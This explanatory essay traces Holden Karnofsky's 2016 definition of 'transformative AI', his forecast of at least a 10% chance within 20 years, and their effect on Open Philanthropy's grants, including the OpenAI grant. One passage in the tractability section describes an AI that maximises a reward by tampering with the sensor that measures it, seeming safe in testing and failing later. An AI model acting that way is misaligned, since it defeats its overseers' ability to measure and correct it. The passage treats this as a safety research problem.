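# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 Post on Transformative AI: The Definition, the 10% Forecast and Their Influence

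## What the 2016 post meant by "transformative AI"

"Transformative AI" means artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as farming or industrialisation did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky's blog post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May 2016. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007, and by 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff chose causes by asking how much was at stake, how little others were doing and how much a funder could achieve. They also practised "hits-based giving", which meant funding work that would probably fail but would do enormous good if it succeeded.

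A blog post by the head of Open Philanthropy mattered more than it might have at another organisation. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to rely on the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. In the May post, he defined "transformative AI" and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He left the dangers, and what a funder might do about them, to a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

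The term came out of Karnofsky's work as a philanthropist, where he wanted to know the most extreme outcome imaginable for any cause, even an unlikely one. In US policy, the answer had been changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For some causes, he thought it made sense to ask whether anything could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought AI might compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but that most of the issues Open Philanthropy worked on could not.

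### Two definitions

The short definition follows directly. Transformative AI is AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that this left a great deal to judgement, so he supplied a detailed definition as well. Anything that fits at least one of these descriptions counts:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, where people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale above.
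- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or tasks that earned over 50% of the world's wages.
- Technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky used the word "unaided" in describing AI scientists to distinguish them clearly from the systems of 2016. He did not expect AI scientists to work alone, and thought people and machines might well make faster progress together.

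The description about jobs is the easiest to check because it specifies a price and a fixed set of work, so new occupations don't change the threshold. But much of the world's employment is physical and badly paid, while desk work in rich countries earns a large share of wages. An AI confined to a computer might therefore meet the threshold for wages well before the one for jobs.

The descriptions about science and about AI-centred technology are harder to apply, because both depend on what eventually drives a historic transition. If AI systems designed a new energy technology in 2035 with no human help, whether they were transformative AI would depend on whether that technology later remade civilisation and whether people named it as the main cause. Nobody could know that in 2036, when the forecast runs out. This fits poorly with Karnofsky's stated aim for the detailed definition, which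 was to help a reader imagine judging, at a given date, whether transformative AI had arrived. Even for the industrial revolution, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that scholars disagree about how much the steam engine contributed by itself, so steam might not meet the "widely credited" test if it is taken literally.

Karnofsky also warned that neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI that could do most 2016 jobs cheaply would meet the detailed definition, but it would not precipitate a transition if every government banned its use. Conversely, an AI could meet the short definition by doing nine-tenths of the research behind an energy revolution, even if it needed human scientists for the rest, could not do most jobs, and was arguably not itself the technology that drove the change. Karnofsky claimed only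 that whatever meets the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one.

### Why Karnofsky did not just say AGI

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, whereas several established terms describe what a machine can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

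Karnofsky meant his term to be, for the most part, the easiest of the four to satisfy. A machine that met any of the older definitions could probably do most of the jobs that existed in 2016, and so would count. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's site, he made an exception for a machine that cost more than the people it would replace. He thought this was a minor discrepancy because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

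Transformative AI need not be AGI. Karnofsky's main example was AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such a system might be useless at most of what people do, and it need not be conscious or have emotions. It would still be transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Strictly, it might meet only the short definition, since people would still have to run the experiments.

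Karnofsky gave two reasons for including these cases. First, such lopsided AI could bring benefits and risks that differ from those of superintelligence but are still well worth a funder's attention. Second, his forecast relied on there being many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does. The broad definition therefore raises the probability in his forecast, because the more kinds of AI count as transformative, the more likely one is to be developed by a given date. But in the companion post, he wrote that a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would call transformative, so transformative AI is more likely than AI that could cause such an accident.

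Some economists have since given the term a more demanding meaning. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote Karnofsky's short definition but use the term for AI that beats humans at every economically valuable task and so could automate all labour. Their threshold is somewhat above AGI, whereas Karnofsky's was below it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise write about systems that can automate essentially all work. Karnofsky's example of an AI scientist with limited abilities in other areas would meet neither definition. Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) stays closer to the original but attributes to Karnofsky a transition "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions, which his definition does not require.

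### The charge of vagueness

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone like the term but think people have used it carelessly. They compare Karnofsky's short definition with three later ones. Dafoe (2018) wrote of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Horowitz (2018) meant AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very broad range. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) meant systems whose long-term effects may be as profound as the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find all four ambiguous. They grant that a historical comparison is more specific than a word like "radical", but say it is still unclear what being comparable to the industrial revolution would involve.

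This criticism seems right about the short definition, but it has less force against the detailed one, which the comparison omits. The detailed definition at least gives a percentage of wages and a cost.

Their remedy starts with practically irreversible change, which no group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. They then sort such changes by breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are).

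| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mostly within one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Wider use of existing surveillance tools, or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible, across most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Systems that automate decisions from end to end, or that people can talk to |
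| Radically transformative | Broad, and extreme enough to shift measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or automate much of science |

Karnofsky's meaning fits the bottom row. But the middle row is named simply "transformative AI", so anyone who adopts the scheme uses his term for changes on the scale of electricity, which he did not mean. The scheme also treats surveillance differently. Karnofsky allowed that it might drive a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it as an example of narrow transformation, though they accept that someone could argue for a more transformative category if it made authoritarian rule robust.

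### How large, and how to measure it

Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy, reported in his 2019 note *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how large a change it described. He did not blame them, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was common and usually meant something much smaller.

To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's 2016 post had suggested that AI might qualify as transformative by speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. That is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's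 chart, on which the Scientific Revolution was a far smaller event than industrialisation.

In a footnote to the note on Open Philanthropy's site, Muehlhauser said he did not necessarily expect the full impact to have arrived within a few decades. He thought developments in AI might by then have "locked in" the impact, much as the industrial revolution's effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. On this reading, the forecast is harder to refute, because an ordinary-looking economy in 2036 would not be enough by itself.

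Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, wanted a definition she could model, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) turned the historical analogy into a growth rate. The report was a draft and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Matthew Barnett quotes the passage in a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that speeds up growth tenfold again, from the current 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At 20%, the world economy would double in under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Cotra called this "a very extreme standard" and noted that most economists would find even 6% growth implausible this century.

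Under Cotra's definition, software is transformative if it would cause this acceleration were people to use it everywhere it was profitable. Such software would still count if regulators kept it out of most industries and growth stayed at 3%. Restatements tend to omit this condition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives Cotra's meaning simply as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, which sounds like a test of measured growth.

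Even with the condition, this test differs from a test of ability. An examiner can check whether a system writes software or diagnoses disease as well as a person, but whether it would multiply growth by ten also depends on the rest of the economy. An AI that could do the tasks behind 60% of world wages would meet Karnofsky's jobs description, but it could fail Cotra's test if the remaining work limited growth. Davidson considers this possibility among the objections to explosive growth. Surveillance technology that entrenched a world dictatorship could also meet Karnofsky's definition without increasing growth.

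In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defended the focus on effects. She said it was meant to capture what could be intensely good or bad about AI without getting into whether AI would be a single program or could love. She admitted that the definition lacked concreteness, so for her model she used a proxy based more on ability, which was the date when it would become affordable to train one model that would set off the transition if people deployed copies of it everywhere. She thought a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person would be enough, but that a somewhat less capable system with gaps in its abilities might also be enough.

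Karnofsky later defined the term more loosely. His explainer of Cotra's work, also titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, uses it for AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", but focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

These differences can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differing definitions also complicate arguments about Open Philanthropy's record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, criticised Cotra's report as a forecast of AGI, and Barnett replied that its target was the tenfold acceleration. The 2016 forecast came before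 that growth figure. Karnofsky used his detailed definition when a prediction needed more detail than the short one gave.

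## Karnofsky's case for at least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky thought the only defensible view of when transformative AI would arrive was one of very high uncertainty. He had seen no data or argument that justified confidence in a date. He nevertheless made a two-part claim about the 20 years to 2036:

- The probability of transformative AI is at least 10%. He held this with moderate robustness, meaning that he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more.
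- The probability is at least 1%. He held this with high robustness, meaning that he was highly confident such an investigation would arrive at 1% or more.

The 10% and 1% figures are both minimums. Karnofsky gave no central estimate, and in the companion post he wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He didn't think further research could realistically lower the 10% figure below 1%. Someone could hold both views if, for example, they put the chance at 15%, thought the odds were three to one that years of study would leave their estimate at 10% or above, and were almost sure it would stay above 1%.

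### Surveys and computing trends

Karnofsky began with surveys of experts, the evidence he thought readers would want first, although he gave it much less weight than what followed. Muehlhauser (2015) had reviewed these surveys for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*. In most of them, the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been selected objectively. The one exception he found was a 2013 survey described by Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, a group they called TOP100, when high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. Twenty-nine replied.

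| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

Both 10% dates fall before 2036, though the mean is only two years earlier. High-level machine intelligence is mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI, so based on these answers, transformative AI should be more likely than high-level machine intelligence by 2036.

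Karnofsky still had major reservations. He believed that most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also saw possible biases in both directions. People who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. But they may also have extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the increase in money and people entering the field, which would make their dates too late. Google, for example, had bought the AI lab DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. Muehlhauser also worried that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable when nobody can see a path to it and anything later seems overconfident.

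Computing trends got even less weight. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then work out when a machine that powerful will be affordable. Muehlhauser listed one calculation in which that much computing power already cost about $3 an hour, and others that gave dates from about 2019 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for some time, for example, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could fend for itself in the wild. The trends roughly agreed with the surveys, but he suspected that well-known hardware forecasts had influenced the experts' answers, in which case the agreement meant little.

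### Deep learning and the core open problems

Karnofsky was most persuaded by an argument about the technology itself. Many people he spoke to assumed that AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, such as one algorithm for reading scientific papers and a quite different one for designing experiments. Others thought a few general methods might bring rapid progress on almost everything, perhaps because the brain reuses a small set of algorithms. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view. Much of AI's past progress had been specialised, but he saw recent results as evidence for general methods.

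Most of those results came from deep learning, a general way of fitting very complex models to data. In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and an error means the right label is not among the top five guesses. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The error rate on a standard speech transcription test fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. In March 2016, two months before Karnofsky's post, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

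The range of these successes mattered more to his argument than any single score. One family of methods had advanced vision, speech and Go, and had also produced human-like play on many Atari video games without tuning for each game. The footnotes on Open Philanthropy's site caution that ImageNet programs did badly on pictures very different from the contest's photographs, so they did not match human vision in general. They also note that the Atari researchers trained a separate copy of their system for every game, so they had a general method but not yet a single system with many skills.

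Karnofsky's central hypothesis was that deep learning might be most of what transformative AI needed. He saw a "live possibility" that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope and generality, would produce AI that outperformed humans in enough fields to be transformative.

To judge how plausible this was, he relied mainly on three technical advisers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford. Over several months they had been writing a document on the "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. They also discussed research that might solve these problems. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting with them and three other early-career researchers, and all six kept refining the document.

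Karnofsky thought it was not clear that there were many core problems. Many of the problems might share a solution or be solved by better deep learning. None clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could identify several difficult steps, some of them slow because experiments and regulatory approval take time. He accepted that the group might have overlooked many problems, and that a known one, unsupervised learning (roughly, learning from data that nobody has labelled), could prove hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically.

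Karnofsky wrote that the advisers' subjective views, taken together, pointed to a 10% or greater probability of transformative AI within 20 years. He said that a longer and more diverse list of problems, or a different conclusion from the advisers, could have led him to a much lower number. Later survey dates or slower computing trends would have mattered "secondarily".

In its strongest form, the argument is that AI was advancing quickly with an unusually general method, and that well-informed people had looked for obstacles and found none that would clearly take more than 20 years to overcome. The surveys and trends also supported the forecast, though they were poor evidence. Karnofsky found no solid justification for a probability below 10%.

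The weakest step in Karnofsky's argument is going from "no clear obstacle" to a probability, which rested only on the advisers' judgement. Researchers could name the obstacles to stem-cell meat because they had a fair idea of how to make it. Nobody had a comparable idea of how to build a machine that could do most human work, so a short list of problems might have reflected ignorance more than closeness to the goal.

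### The objections Karnofsky answered

AI researchers had been wrong before. Armstrong and Sotala, of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and looked just like non-expert predictions and past failed ones. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Karnofsky's 20-year window is in the middle of that range, although he claimed only that AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by then, not that it would.

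His reply drew on a study by Muehlhauser, who read histories of AI and tracked down old predictions in their original context. Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive, machine-led advance in science would come in 1978. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s focused more on narrow commercial software. Opinion was divided even near the peak. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% expected them to take more than 50. Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one period of real over-optimism, but not enough false alarms to count strongly against his forecast.

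This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field makes the same mistake every decade, but it is less reassuring about Karnofsky's own method. He admitted there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early optimists. Muehlhauser guessed, without being confident, that the optimists' most substantive critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, would have persuaded him. Karnofsky's method of asking talented researchers in an exciting field what obstacles they could see might well have produced a badly wrong answer in 1960. The best defence is that a 10% forecast already allows for a large chance that the researchers are wrong again.

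Another objection was that such an extreme claim should face a very high burden of proof. Karnofsky partly agreed, but noted that two transitions on this scale had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, and that each had arguably made another more likely by speeding up innovation. He added that expert surveys seemed to imply a 90% chance of transformative AI well within 200 years.

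He did not turn these points into numbers, but we can make rough estimates. Two transitions in 10,000 years is a rate of 0.4% per 20-year period, and one in 300 years is about 7%. History alone therefore doesn't support a figure as high as 10%, and these rates cover transitions from any cause. The surveys support it better. A 90% chance spread evenly over 200 years gives 9% for every 20-year period, so anyone who accepts the long-run figure should find 10% plausible. The long-run figure is shaky, though, because Müller and Bostrom left out answers of "never" when they calculated their averages. Of the 170 respondents across all their groups, 28 chose "never" for the 90% date, compared with only two for the 10% date.

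Karnofsky also had to deal with "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a problem with tiny probabilities and huge rewards. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers Pascal a magical reward for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That offer is worth 100 days on average, and the wallet is worth only one day to Pascal, so he hands it over. This reasoning can justify almost anything if someone promises a large enough reward.

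Karnofsky had previously used this objection against arguments for funding work on AI risk. He still thought that being unable to prove a probability very low was no reason to call it reasonably high. But he said his 10% estimate was different because it came from a serious investigation that could have given another answer. He thought it would take at least another six to twelve months of work, or new information, to bring it below 10%.

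As a check that 10% was not just his default for exciting technologies, he named two other developments that might have looked about as likely before any investigation. He gave each a 5% chance or less within 20 years:

- meat derived from stem cells that could compete with traditional meat for real-world demand;
- a broad-spectrum cancer drug about as effective as Gleevec, a highly successful leukaemia drug.

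A footnote on Open Philanthropy's site excludes cases where AI was a main driver of the advance. Two examples that Karnofsky chose himself cannot show that his probabilities were accurate, but they suggest he was making distinctions. His 10% is also far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. But the reply only covers the arrival of transformative AI. The chance that any particular grant would prevent a catastrophe must be much smaller, and he put no number on it.

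Readers could not check the most important evidence. Karnofsky acknowledged that his view came from a large number of undocumented conversations and that he was not aiming to be highly convincing. Anyone could repeat his review of surveys and trends, but he did not think these would justify the forecast by themselves. The document on core problems was not public, and even with a copy, a reader would struggle to judge whether the problems were the right ones. He could think of only two ways for an outsider to reach his view, which were to become a technical expert or to build high-trust relationships with technical experts, so everyone else had to decide how far to trust Karnofsky and his advisers.

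Those advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. They were fairly junior, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. In the companion post, Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He defended relying on them by saying that all three were at the cutting edge of their field and that he had no access to such detailed discussions anywhere else.

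Open Philanthropy had also asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers its staff did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and got 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI. Their general support is therefore weak evidence for the forecast.

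### From sceptic to funder

Karnofsky had been sceptical of work on AI risk for years. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he first heard the arguments in 2007 from people who admired Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). He found the subject fascinating, but few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, which he took as a sign that strong counterarguments existed. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In 2012 he published a long critique, arguing among other things that future AI might work more like a tool than an independent agent.

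Karnofsky began to change his mind after moving to San Francisco in 2013. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many AI researchers were uninterested in the risks but had no concrete reasons for dismissing them. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Instead it attracted a great deal of positive attention, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools. By early 2015 he believed the risk was real. He changed his mind about timing during that year, which made the cause even more attractive to him.

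During the same period, Karnofsky came to trust the effective altruism community more, which he said made him more inclined to believe its arguments about AI. He thought his changing social circle was also a relatively minor factor. That makes the worry about an echo chamber harder to dismiss.

### How the forecast became a priority

In the companion post, Karnofsky assessed AI against Open Philanthropy's three criteria, starting with importance. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but he thought transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe if terrorists or authoritarians misused it, or if a highly capable system pursued a goal its designers had specified badly. He argued that the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored that they more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years".

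Suppose, in an example that is not Karnofsky's, that a funder can choose between a cause that is certain to matter and AI risk, which will matter with probability *p* but has stakes *K* times as large. If the two are equally neglected and tractable, they are equally good choices when *p* × *K* = 1. AI risk is then the better choice only if its stakes are more than ten times as large at a probability of 10%, or more than a hundred times as large at 1%.

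If the certain cause were worth $300 billion a year, roughly the scale of Open Philanthropy's most ambitious policy scenarios, AI would have to be worth more than $3 trillion a year at a 10% probability, or more than $30 trillion at 1%. The larger sum is over a third of the world's economic output in 2016, but a change on the scale of the industrial revolution could plausibly exceed it. The 1% claim was therefore useful, since the case for AI could hold even if the forecast turned out to be ten times too high. However, the calculation favors AI by assuming that transformative AI always brings a danger that a funder can do something about. If that were true only one time in ten, the stakes would have to be 100 times as large as the certain cause's at 10%, and 1,000 times as large at 1%.

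Karnofsky chose 20 years partly because he thought a philanthropist should treat that time frame as "urgent". Philanthropy often works by helping fields and institutions grow, which can take a very long time to produce results. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have considered AI important enough to be a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have given it such a high priority that year.

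Karnofsky's argument that the risks were neglected did not depend on the forecast. Only a few organisations focused on the risks, and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI research. The only similarly large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to argue that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical safety work done now would probably be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, because the methods have less time to change. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that there was plenty of worthwhile work to do whatever the date. One problem to work on, for example, is that a system that learns by maximising a reward might find a way to tamper with the sensor that measures it. It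 might do so only once it was sophisticated and had access to a lot of real-world data, so it could appear safe in testing and fail later.

Karnofsky called the decision a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was making on any other focus area that year. It was mainly a bet of senior staff time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make. He planned to review it formally in about a year.

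## What the forecast changed in funding and careers

The forecast most clearly affected Open Philanthropy, where the belief behind it was already guiding decisions before Karnofsky published the post in May 2016. He had changed his mind during 2015 about when transformative AI might arrive, and that same year Open Philanthropy helped the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, fund a round of grants on AI risk. It is much harder to establish whether the post changed anyone's plans elsewhere.

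Funding was so scarce at the time that one large funder could change what much of the field did. In an August 2015 report, Karnofsky's team put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, at about $1 million each. A couple of newer organisations worked on the same problems, and Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers.

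### The first grants

In the companion post, Karnofsky warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums. He planned to use the senior staff time he was committing to look for four main kinds of grant:

- support for existing organisations and researchers who could use money straight away;
- work on the technical problems behind AI accidents, through academic centres, workshops or individual researchers;
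- independent analysis of policy and strategy;
- "pipeline building", such as fellowships, to produce more people who understood both machine learning and its risks.

A year later, Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, described what had come of this. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, restated the forecast as a greater than 10% chance by 2036, giving the year so that the 20-year window would not keep sliding forward. But Open Philanthropy had begun to use the number differently. In 2016 it was a discount that the stakes had to outweigh. By 2017 the staff increasingly thought they could make the most difference if AI came early. A major test for their work was therefore whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. (Dewey said AGI here, not transformative AI.)

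A funder can sensibly plan around an outcome it thinks unlikely if its money would do the most good in that case. Open Philanthropy's grants are therefore a poor guide to what its staff expected. Someone who saw only the grants might conclude that Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI would probably arrive by 2036, which Karnofsky never claimed.

Most of the early effort went into building an academic field. Dewey explained that a field needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and that each is hard to get without the others. The biggest academic grants went to Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. MIRI got $3.75 million in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence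 Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That was nearly four times MIRI's annual budget two years earlier.

Dewey argued that getting machine learning PhD students to start on these problems was among the best ways to have experts ready soon, because they already had many of the necessary skills. This was his answer to the apparent mismatch between the slow training of researchers and a test based on transformative AI arriving early. He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, since no academic discipline already contained the right people. He called the work so far "pretty scattered and experimental".

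### The OpenAI grant

The forecast figured most explicitly in a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

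Open Philanthropy reasoned that the whole cause would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years or sooner. In that case, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Close involvement would let Open Philanthropy affect how OpenAI handled safety. The forecast supports only the first of these claims. The claim about OpenAI's importance was a bet on a particular lab, and it has held up very well. People still argue about the claim that close involvement would give Open Philanthropy influence over safety.

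They also argue about how Open Philanthropy reached the decision. To its credit, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding. But it had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable labs "based in large part" on its advisers' views. Amodei was also one of the three advisers behind the 10% estimate, so he had helped to make the cause look urgent and may well have helped to choose OpenAI, where he worked.

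The more common complaint is about the grant's consequences. When Patel raised the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky himself summarised the objection that OpenAI had sped up AI and added to the hype, leaving less time to prepare. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate question from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

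*What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, covered the grant's effect on OpenAI. One defender, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. In the defender's view, OpenAI would more likely have run short of money sooner and raised its 2019 funding earlier.

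A critic answered by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. With $30 million, a lab with no other money could buy 30 draws and have a 26% chance of at least one success. A lab that already had $1 billion to spend would gain almost nothing from 30 more. The critic accepted that the effect of the $30 million shrinks as other funding grows, so its size depends heavily on how much of the "up to $1B" pledged by OpenAI's original funders was really available. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, rejected the comparison altogether, saying that a good story and smaller milestones had been enough to persuade investors there.

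The defender's case about money seems stronger, given how many other backers OpenAI had. The case for the board seat is weaker. The defender said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but also said that influence on a board is hard to establish and that the law might limit what anyone could share. Neither side named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him.

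### What qualified for funding

Karnofsky's definition also affected which subjects Open Philanthropy would fund. In the companion post, he gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality caused by automation. He expected these problems to develop gradually, to be less extreme than misuse or accidents, and to attract more attention from others. They could be very serious without being a global catastrophe.

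By late 2020, Open Philanthropy was explicitly using the definition to limit its AI governance grants. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* restricted the programme to work that might improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI, and credited the term to the 2016 post. Applicants did not need to be concerned about transformative AI themselves. A group that cared only about making present-day systems reliable could get a grant if staff thought its work would also improve that outcome.

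Because the definition concerns effects, it could also cover quite limited software that a definition based on AGI would have excluded. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a few narrow AI systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an accidental war.

However, the definition was partly a convenient label. Open Philanthropy's AI work belonged to its "longtermist" portfolio, meaning grants chosen for their effect on humanity's long-run future. According to a footnote, the team focused on the transformative AI scenarios that mattered most from that point of view. It used the term "transformative AI" because it seemed more concrete than "AI systems of likely longtermist importance".

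A relevant project was not necessarily worth funding, because it could do harm. Tighter regulation, for instance, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth only 20. Hits-based funders can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but they have much more reason to avoid grants that might do harm.

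Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. The recipients included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### How much money followed

The amounts were modest for years. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that yearly giving rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after inflation. Working back from its projections, the trend line rises from roughly $3 million in 2015 to $59 million in 2021. Actual totals varied widely from year to year, and the line accounts for only 42% of the variation. The projection for 2025 was $105 million.

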